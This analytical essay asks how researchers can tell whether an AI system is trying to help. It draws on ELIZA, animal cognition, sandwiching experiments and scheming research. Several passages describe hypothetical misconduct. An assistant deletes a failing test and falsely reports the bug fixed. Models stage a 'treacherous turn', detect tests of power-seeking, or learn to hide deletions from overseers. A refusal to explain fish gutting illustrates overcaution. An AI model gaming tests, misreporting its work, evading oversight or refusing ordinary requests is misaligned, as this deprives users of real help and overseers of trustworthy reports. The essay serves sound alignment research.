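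The researchers conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, appears later, or doesn't exist. Their result covers only one task, and *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* notes that other studies over the past twenty years have tested infants' reactions to comforting and fairness. An infant could also see that one shape was helping but not care which shape it picked up. So the hill experiment isn't firm evidence that the tendency is inborn, but this doesn't change the 1944 finding that adults saw living things in the film.

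### What ELIZA's users supplied

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, looked for keywords in what the user typed. Each keyword had a few patterns for turning the user's sentence into a reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy about my job", the program could take "unhappy about my job", change "my" to "your", and put "How long have you been" in front. If it found no keyword, it might write "Please go on".

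Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because people assume that a therapist has a purpose in asking even about something obvious. If you tell a therapist about a long boat trip and she asks you to tell her about boats, you don't conclude that she has never heard of them. ELIZA had no information about boats, but its users could still assume that it had a purpose in asking, which is probably part of why Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with it.

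People now call this the ELIZA effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose a broader term, "linguistic pareidolia", in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. It means seeing a mind in text because the text resembles human writing, much as one might see a face in a cloud. They think that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it. Their article is a conceptual review, so it is more useful for understanding why people do this than how often.

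Freire and colleagues discuss a claim by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that the impression of an agent soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with modern language models. They reply that models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, and that even a lasting impression may be false. A better program might just produce a stronger ELIZA effect. The warning is sensible, but an assistant that keeps track of what you want for an hour has shown some abilities that helping requires and that ELIZA lacked, though it has not yet shown a motive to help.

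One explanation of the tendency, which Freire and colleagues take from the psychologist Justin Barrett, is that mistaking a bush for a predator does much less harm than mistaking a predator for a bush. If being caught is 100 times as bad as running away needlessly, an animal does best to run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 101, even though it will often be running from a bush.

This may explain why people see agents everywhere, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would see friendly ones. Wrongly seeing a stranger as helpful does more harm than overlooking a helpful one. Someone who turns down real help with a suitcase has to carry it himself, while someone who hands it to the wrong person may have it stolen. Likewise, a person who thinks a program is trying to help them may follow its medical advice without checking it, and Freire and colleagues worry that people already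 treat conversational systems as friends or trusted experts.

### What programmers call things

Researchers can be misled by the names they give to parts of their own programs. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against labels such as "goal" and "understand", which he called wishful mnemonics. He suggested giving the part a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether one could still persuade anybody that it did some of the work of understanding. He also thought that the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles, had caused a lot of needless excitement because of its grand name, and that it should have had a duller one describing how it searched.

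The program that buys fruit does badly on this test. If we call its estimate of what H wants G0034, the estimate is just a number that goes up when oranges land in a bin, and we are much less tempted to say that the program cares about H. But renaming can't remove anything that was really there. A robot that changes its behaviour according to what H knows will still do so whatever its programmer calls the variables.

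### Lessons from the talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares recent research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Its criticisms apply equally to claims that a system is trying to help.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have been making up a new phrase, or she may just have named the water and then the bird. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, but nobody had counted.

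Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realising it. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, got his answers in much the same way from the people around him. In his most famous "sentence", which was 16 signs long, Nim asked for an orange over and over. Terrace suggested that the apes had learned that a flurry of signs brought the treat sooner. Under this explanation, Nim was not using grammar but was still trying to get an orange, so a simpler explanation of one mental ability can leave a motive in place.

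Summerfield and colleagues say the field failed because researchers over-attributed human traits, relied on anecdote, lacked control conditions, and had no theory of what would count as language. They find similar faults in many, but not all, studies of scheming. A common one is to treat any departure from perfect behaviour as a sign of bad intent. A tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and we can't tell which from one call.

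They also think the story around an experiment can have too much influence on how people interpret a model's behavior. A model that is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better may waver between them without alarming anyone. If it wavers in the same way between finishing a task and letting someone shut it down, it seems to want to survive. A story about kindness could mislead people just as easily, since a model that wavered between keeping its answers short and comforting a widow might look compassionate.

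The Gardners were fond of the chimpanzee Washoe and stood to gain professionally if she learned to sign, which may have made them too quick to see language in her gestures. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that people who worry about dangerous AI may likewise be too quick to see bad motives in it. People who sell an assistant, or enjoy its company, have reason to see helpful motives that are not there.

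Even so, they accept that mentalistic language, meaning words like "believes", "wants" and "pretends", is hard to avoid and often reasonable, and they don't recommend banning it. They ask researchers to check what each word implies. Saying that a system deceived someone, for example, implies that it kept an accurate representation of the facts while giving out a false one. Researchers should be cautious about the word if their experiment can't establish both. By the same standard, "it was trying to help" implies that the system registered what the person wanted and acted as it did for that reason.

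They also separate propensity from capability, and say nobody knows how the two are related or whether both grow with model size. They want better experiments because they think AI systems with bad aims could be a serious risk.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the field will lose its credibility if it makes weak claims, in reply to researchers who might say the stakes are too high to wait for good evidence. Researchers can also take precautions without making such claims, just as someone can run from a rustling bush without believing there is a leopard in it.

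### The minds that people missed

Scientists have also made the opposite mistake of overlooking mental abilities that animals do have. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, from the time of GPT-4, describes how the study of animals swung from one mistake to the other. In 1882 George Romanes wrote of scorpions attempting suicide and foxes seeking revenge. Partly in reaction to such claims, the behaviourists of the early twentieth century tried to explain what animals do without mentioning thoughts or feelings. When Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees fishing for termites with sticks in 1960, many critics called her sentimental. Biologists have since found tool use in elephants, dolphins, crabs and birds, and bees can learn abstract rules about sameness and difference.

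Some of the animals had failed because the tests did not suit them. Gibbons ignored tools that experimenters laid on the ground, apparently because their hands are good for swinging through trees and bad at picking things up. When the tools hung from a branch, the gibbons used them. GPT-3 similarly failed many arithmetic word problems until people added "Let's think step by step" to the question. A researcher who had already decided that the ability was missing would not have tried either change.

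People who avoid psychological terms can also miss predictions. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then recommended the tower to tourists visiting Italy. Anyone who described the edit as changing what the model believed would have expected this, but someone who would say only that the model predicts tokens had no particular reason to. Describing a system's aims can help in the same way. If we say the CoinRun agent is heading for the end of the level, we can predict what it will do when the coin moves.

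Animal research doesn't show that every disputed mind is real. Clever Hans never learned to add, and the essay acknowledges that discoveries of clever animals get more attention than mundane explanations of what they did. With both the gibbons and the CoinRun agent, researchers changed the situation to see what would happen. Nobody could do that with Heider and Simmel's film, in which a large triangle seems to chase a small one. If you could drag the small triangle aside, the large one would carry on along the same path.

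### Beating the simpler explanation

Suppose a small calendar assistant warns people when their appointments overlap, and its makers say it is trying to help. A simpler explanation is that it prints a warning whenever two times overlap. Both explanations predict the warnings, so collecting more of them, even timely ones, won't help us decide between the two.

The makers need cases in which the explanations disagree. They could write 100 requests from users who mean to attend both appointments, and 100 from users who say that a colleague will go to one of them. Suppose the assistant gives a warning in 80 of the first set and 76 of the second. The difference is 4 percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 6 points:

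√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 100) ≈ 0.059

There is no good evidence that the assistant responds to what users want, even though 80% of the people who needed a warning got one. If that figure had stayed the same but only 10% of the people who didn't need a warning had got one, the simple rule would be wrong.

The two sets of requests should otherwise be as alike as possible. If the word "colleague" appears only in the second set, the assistant may be reacting to the word. The makers should decide beforehand what each explanation predicts, report every case, and have someone judge the answers without knowing which set they came from. As with the gibbons, they also need to check separately that the assistant can understand that a colleague is going instead, to rule out inability.

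A sceptic can always propose a longer rule, such as "warn about overlaps unless someone else is going", just as Povinelli and Vonk could for chimpanzees. The makers can then test the assistant on users with other wishes, such as one who wants to leave the first meeting early or one who has booked two restaurants and will cancel one. If the assistant keeps getting these right, the sceptic's rule will eventually be much more complicated than the explanation that the assistant is trying to give users the schedule they want.

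That still wouldn't distinguish a helper from a flatterer, so the makers need some requests where the helpful answer is unwelcome. For example, a student might book a holiday that overlaps with an exam and ask the assistant only whether the beach looks nice. An assistant that aims to please would praise the beach, while one that is trying to help should mention the exam.

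## Does work on an AI's motives make sense before it is generally capable?

Testing whether a calendar assistant wants to help takes a lot of work, and its makers may wonder whether they should just fix its warnings. Safety researchers have a similar doubt, because many of them worry about far more capable systems, which may have little in common with the ones available for experiments today.

### Practising on the models at hand

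Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed that researchers practise alignment on existing models. GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and she suspected it could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it seemed to "want" to play an improv game as a random internet user rather than give its best advice. She hoped researchers would learn how to make such a model use everything it knows to help people, even people who know less than it does.

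Cotra used "narrowly superhuman" to mean better than some people at a particular task, so the models she had in mind needn't be narrow systems. One commenter pointed out that GPT-3 also knew more than the average person about mechanics, chemistry and politics. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's go program, is narrow, and Cotra thought it less useful to practise on. Counting wins and losses is enough to bring out its full ability, whereas nobody has a simple formula for good health advice. But a clear score isn't always enough, as the CoinRun agent shows, and Cotra allowed that a go program might develop similar problems at some scale.

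Her main suggestion was "sandwiching", or choosing a model that is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. For example, a group of patients might train a model to give medical advice that doctors would approve of. The patients could use any tools to judge its answers, but the doctors would take no part in the training and would only mark the results. If the patients succeeded, the same tools might also work for a model that knows more than any doctor.

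Cotra argues that engineers usually make progress by building prototypes. Researchers who start early may also encounter the worst problems while there is still time to study them and models are too weak to do catastrophic harm.

One commenter compared the patients to a business owner who knows what she wants in a contract and hires a lawyer to write it. People have been in this position for centuries, but an owner who also knew the law would probably still get a better contract. Cotra agreed that sandwiching might need new ideas, and thought that attempting it could lead researchers to them. Another commenter worried that sandwiching would be too easy, because developers could train the model on expert medical advice. That would improve the model without teaching anyone how to supervise one that knows more than the experts, which is why the doctors have to stay out of the training.

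A more serious objection is that getting better health advice from GPT-3 seems unlikely to prevent a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves helpfully during training because it knows it has to, then causes a catastrophe once it is free to. Cotra admitted this weakness in her proposal. She guessed that smaller acts of treachery would come first, so researchers could study those. She also thought that much of the risk came from more ordinary failures.

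Helpful models sell, so Cotra also had to explain why companies wouldn't do this work without encouragement. Her best example was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Christiano led that project because he was worried about long-term risks, and Cotra thought that without him nobody would have published anything comparable for another year or so. Developers now commonly use human feedback to train chat assistants, so at least this part of the work did spread.

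Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a later experiment in which a small model takes the place of the patients. A chat model with about half a billion parameters taught a text predictor with 4 billion. The researchers wanted the pupil to do as well as it could have done with a better teacher, and measured how much of the gap it closed:

gap recovered = (pupil's score − teacher's score) / (pupil's best possible score − teacher's score)

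Suppose the teacher scores 60 and the pupil could reach 80 but actually scores 64.6. The pupil has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.23. Two human researchers recovered this fraction in seven days by improving on methods from earlier work. A team of Claude agents then spent five more days on the problem and closed almost all of the remaining gap.

The pupil had no post-training, so it probably wasn't trying to help anyone. The researchers could still measure how much of its ability the teaching brought out. Researchers can run experiments like this without knowing whether small models have motives. But these experiments can't show whether a more capable model that does well under weak supervision does so in order to help.

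### From weak systems to dangerous ones

*Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) argues for starting work now on the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts, despite two objections. The first is that nobody knows in what ways superintelligence will surpass experts, so nobody can design methods to suit it. The second is that people couldn't supervise it reliably, just as a mediocre mathematician couldn't check an AI's novel proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sandwiching partly answers the second objection, because researchers can practise supervision with proofs that are too hard for a student to check but not for her professor.

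*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* is more pessimistic. As the essay points out, nobody would study the hand-coded opponents in a shooting game from around 2000, or a network that reads handwritten digits, to learn how language models work. Language models may be just as poor a guide to later systems, even though people call them all AI. But methods can carry over to systems that work differently inside. People who worked on digit recognition learned to test a network on examples it hadn't seen in training, and the Othello researchers did the same with games.

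Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss emergent misalignment as some evidence for optimism in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly in general, then training it to behave well in a few ways might make it good in general. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this minor good news. They think it means relatively weak AI systems may be more useful than they had expected, but they don't find it reassuring about superintelligence.

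They doubt that the model has really learned goodness. It may have learned something that often goes with goodness, such as respect for the social consensus, and a superintelligence that pursued this single-mindedly might do terrible things. They mention that Llama 2 refused to explain how to gut a fish because it wasn't "an appropriate or ethical activity". In a weak assistant, a slightly wrong idea of goodness may cause no more trouble than this.

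Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. A weak model will play whatever role people give it. They say that ChatGPT will tell you not to egg on someone who is psychotic, and then egg such a person on. They think the machinery that picks the role is what matters, and nobody knows how to make it pursue one particular concept. This seems to be the stronger of their arguments. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so nobody could tell from those answers how it would respond to someone on a fishing trip.

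*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts AI that is too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed with superintelligence, which must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. All the evidence has to come from the weaker kind. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that the two situations differ, but thinks they may be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

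Whether early testing works depends on the machine. An American hair dryer may burn out in Australia, where the mains voltage is about twice as high, but an engineer who knows this can test it at that voltage in America. The equivalent test for AI would give a model what looks like a real chance to seize power, but a model capable of taking that chance may also be able to detect the test.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that a safe AI has to reject the opportunities to go rogue that it actually meets, but its reasons needn't be especially human, and it needn't want the same long-term outcomes as people. A slightly wrong idea of goodness might be enough to make it reject them. Carlsmith admits that this doesn't answer all the standard concerns, and an AI may respond differently to a pretend opportunity than to a real one.

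Some people hope to avoid a sudden leap by having each model help supervise a slightly more capable successor. The plan depends on how reliable each step is. If every handover independently had a 99% chance of preserving good motives, 20 in a row would succeed about 82% of the time. At 95% per handover, that falls to about 36%.

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) claims that intent alignment is "basically happening" already and compares language models to the world's smartest 12-year-old, who is really nice and somewhat naive. A kind 12-year-old gives some reason to expect a kind adult because people have seen many children grow up, but nobody has seen what these models will turn into.

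Failures in weak systems can be more informative than successes. If a training method can't stop a weak model from flattering people, there is little reason to trust it with a stronger one, unless the method failed because the weak model lacked the abilities it relies on.

### Treating AI systems as services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argues that researchers have relied too heavily on the idea of AI as a mind with goals. He prefers to describe AI systems by the tasks they perform for people. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, people could automate almost everything with a large collection of services, including some that develop new services. Agents would be one kind of product among many. He gives translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and still be safe.

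Developers who take this approach can decide what counts as a good translation, restrict the information and resources a translation program can use, and test what it produces. They don't need to ask what the program is trying to do. Drexler accepts that a system may consistently tend towards some result. He calls this a tropism, like a plant's growth towards light, and distinguishes it from having a will.

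This works well for translators and digit recognisers. It is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, which are now in wide use. Drexler wrote that agents with general intelligence offer "no compelling value", but many customers seem to find value in the agents they can buy so far. He could reply that a coding agent that finishes one job and waits for the next is still a service. He also intended his model partly as a recommendation, which developers are free to ignore. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* notes that there may be pressures towards agents even if advanced AI needn't consist of them. Drexler called for more study of how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging.

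He later argued in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that our intuitions about intelligence are unreliable because every intelligence we had known until now was a product of evolution. In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry makes a related point about the word "goal", which we use both for an animal's fixed drives, such as self-preservation, and for the narrow targets of a program. Boudry says that AI systems have only the targets, and that they will do nothing indefinitely if nobody asks them anything.

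A taxi driver may also wait all day for a passenger, but once one gets in, we can ask whether he is trying to take her home or to run up the fare. A helper doesn't need a drive to preserve itself either, so Boudry's distinction is more relevant to fears of an AI takeover than to whether an assistant is trying to help.

*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses "want" more loosely, for any system that brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. The essay predicts that this kind of wanting will come with the ability to do long tasks, because obstacles keep coming up in the real world. By this standard, the CoinRun agent wants to reach the end of the level, but it has no wants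 outside CoinRun.

The more obstacles a system can get past, the harder it is to specify as a service. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to get a refund from an airline. The agent could quote the airline's rules or lie about a death in the family, and no developer can list every possible method in advance. It helps to know whether the agent is trying to do what the traveller wants or only to get the money, because that makes its behaviour easier to predict. It is still sensible to limit the agent's access to her bank account whatever it is trying to do, as Drexler's approach would suggest.

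### Helpful, honest and harmless

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They thought that language models had become general enough for researchers to tackle alignment directly, and that anyone who can work on a problem directly needs a good excuse not to. They shared the concern that extremely capable systems may be different in kind, but wanted to establish an aligned baseline with current models first. If they kept failing, they would at least learn which problems were hardest.

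Their definition includes trying, although it seems to be only about conduct. A helpful assistant should make "a clear attempt" to perform a harmless task or answer the question. It should also ask for details it needs, and suggest a better approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, which is very laborious. An observer can judge most of this without looking inside the model. A wrong answer may still be a clear attempt, provided it isn't lazy.

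In an appendix, Askell and colleagues explain all three words by what the assistant will always "try" to do. They say even a perfectly aligned agent can fail because it misunderstands what someone wants, is wrong about the world, or can't carry out what it intends. This is very close to Christiano's definition. Their account of honesty also goes beyond outward conduct, because they want an assistant to be honest about its own abilities, not just to copy the replies of a humble and honest expert. A model that learned to imitate a travel agent might politely imply that it can book a flight when it can't.

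"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) tested a simple method on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each conversation began with a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 made-up conversations with a good assistant. The prompt made models better at choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies, and the benefit grew with model size. The prompted models also often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the sample conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request.

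Larger models did other tasks about as well with the long prompt meant to make them helpful as without it. Small models typically did worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them. Someone who tested only small models might have concluded that making a model more helpful makes it somewhat less capable, which is a practical reason to be careful with evidence from weak systems.

### Urgent problems that good motives don't solve

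Researchers who concentrate on motives may neglect other urgent problems. Wei Dai made this objection under Christiano's post, in reply to Shah's division of the problem into motivation and competence. He thought the division could be useful, but he didn't think motivation covered all the urgent problems. His examples were helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. An AI could want to help and still give people power faster than they can learn to use it, or persuade them with a philosophical argument that is wrong.

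Shah replied that a well-motivated AI should easily realise that it ought to help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. He was less hopeful about manipulation, since defending people against it probably takes great competence, but he thought that problem was further away. Wei Dai answered that realising one should help is much easier than actually helping. What counts as irreversible also depends on one's values. For example, someone who fears that technology will spread suffering through space may see irreversible harm in every year of ordinary progress.

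Christiano didn't think it was obvious that alignment was more important than the problems Wei Dai had raised, but he still wanted to work on the two separately. Another comment in the discussion gives an example where this might not be possible. A perfect imitation of a person who wants to help would have the right motive, but there is no clear way to combine that motive with greater competence.

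Wei Dai was thinking of powerful systems, but his point applies at least as well to weak ones. If a spam filter hides a hospital's messages, the problem is urgent, and people can fix it without discussing the filter's motives.

### What to do about a fault

The table gives invented faults for four kinds of system, sorted by what would fix them.

| System | What to ask | Needs more ability | Needs a better specification | Needs different training |
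|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Which messages does it get wrong, and what does each error cost? | It can't read text inside pictures | It hides anything slightly more likely to be spam than not | It hides nearly everything written in Portuguese |
| Protein-structure predictor | How accurate is it, and does its stated confidence match its accuracy? | It misplaces parts of very large proteins | It predicts the protein's shape alone, but the user needs its shape with a drug attached | It is too confident about proteins unlike those in its training |
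| Small chat model | Did it understand the request, and does it still have track of it? | It doesn't know that anchovies are fish | Nobody told it that the user is vegetarian | It agrees that anchovies are vegetarian if the user says so |
| Frontier assistant | Did it know what the user wanted, could it have done it, and did it hide anything? | It can't find a bug | The user asked only for the tests to pass | It deletes a failing test and says it fixed the bug |

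A spam filter's makers can often specify what they want with a number. Suppose that hiding a genuine message is 9 times as bad as letting spam through, and that p is the probability that a message is spam. The filter should hide the message only if:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9

This is true when p is above 0.9. A filter that hides messages at 0.6 may be estimating the probabilities perfectly. If so, making it more capable won't help, and its makers should change the threshold. The filter that hides Portuguese messages has a fault like the CoinRun agent's, because Portuguese and spam happened to appear together in its training data. Its makers can add genuine Portuguese messages to that data without deciding whether the filter is trying to do anything.

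The same goes for a program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The motives that matter here are mainly those of its users. Someone might want to use its predictions to help design a poison, and the remedy is to control who can use the program.

Developers should check a small chat model's abilities before they consider its motives. If it suggests an anchovy pizza to a vegetarian, they can ask it in a new conversation whether anchovies are fish. They can also repeat that the user is vegetarian just before the request, in case the model had lost track. If it passes both checks but still recommends anchovies to vegetarians who say they love them, its training has probably rewarded agreement, and it needs different training. A long prompt meant to make it more helpful may only confuse it, as the sample conversations presumably confused the small models that Askell and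 colleagues tested.

A frontier assistant can do enough that its developers have to ask about its motives. The developers can start with the three kinds of failure that Askell and colleagues allow an aligned agent. An assistant that deletes a failing test may have thought the user wanted old tests removed, read an outdated note saying the test was obsolete, or meant to move the file and typed the wrong command. The right information or more skill should prevent these mistakes.

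The developers can test this by running the same job again with the mistake ruled out. Suppose the assistant deletes the test in 12 runs out of 50. They tell it that the test is current and the user wants the bug fixed, and check separately that it can fix the bug. If deletions fall to 1 in 50, most of them were probably mistakes. If the assistant still deletes the test in 11 runs, a misunderstanding doesn't explain the deletions, and it needs different training. It would be more worrying if deletions fell only when the developers told it that someone would read the logs, since the assistant would then seem to know that the user objects.

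Retraining may also make the assistant better at hiding deletions, if developers penalise only the ones they catch. In comments on a draft of her proposal, Cotra said she would rather not train models to look good to the tools used to inspect them, so that those tools could still reveal a problem. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed there was a risk but thought it was manageable, because he expected the training process itself to be too dumb to trick a good overseer. He thought a model that was trying to deceive the overseer would be much harder to deal with.
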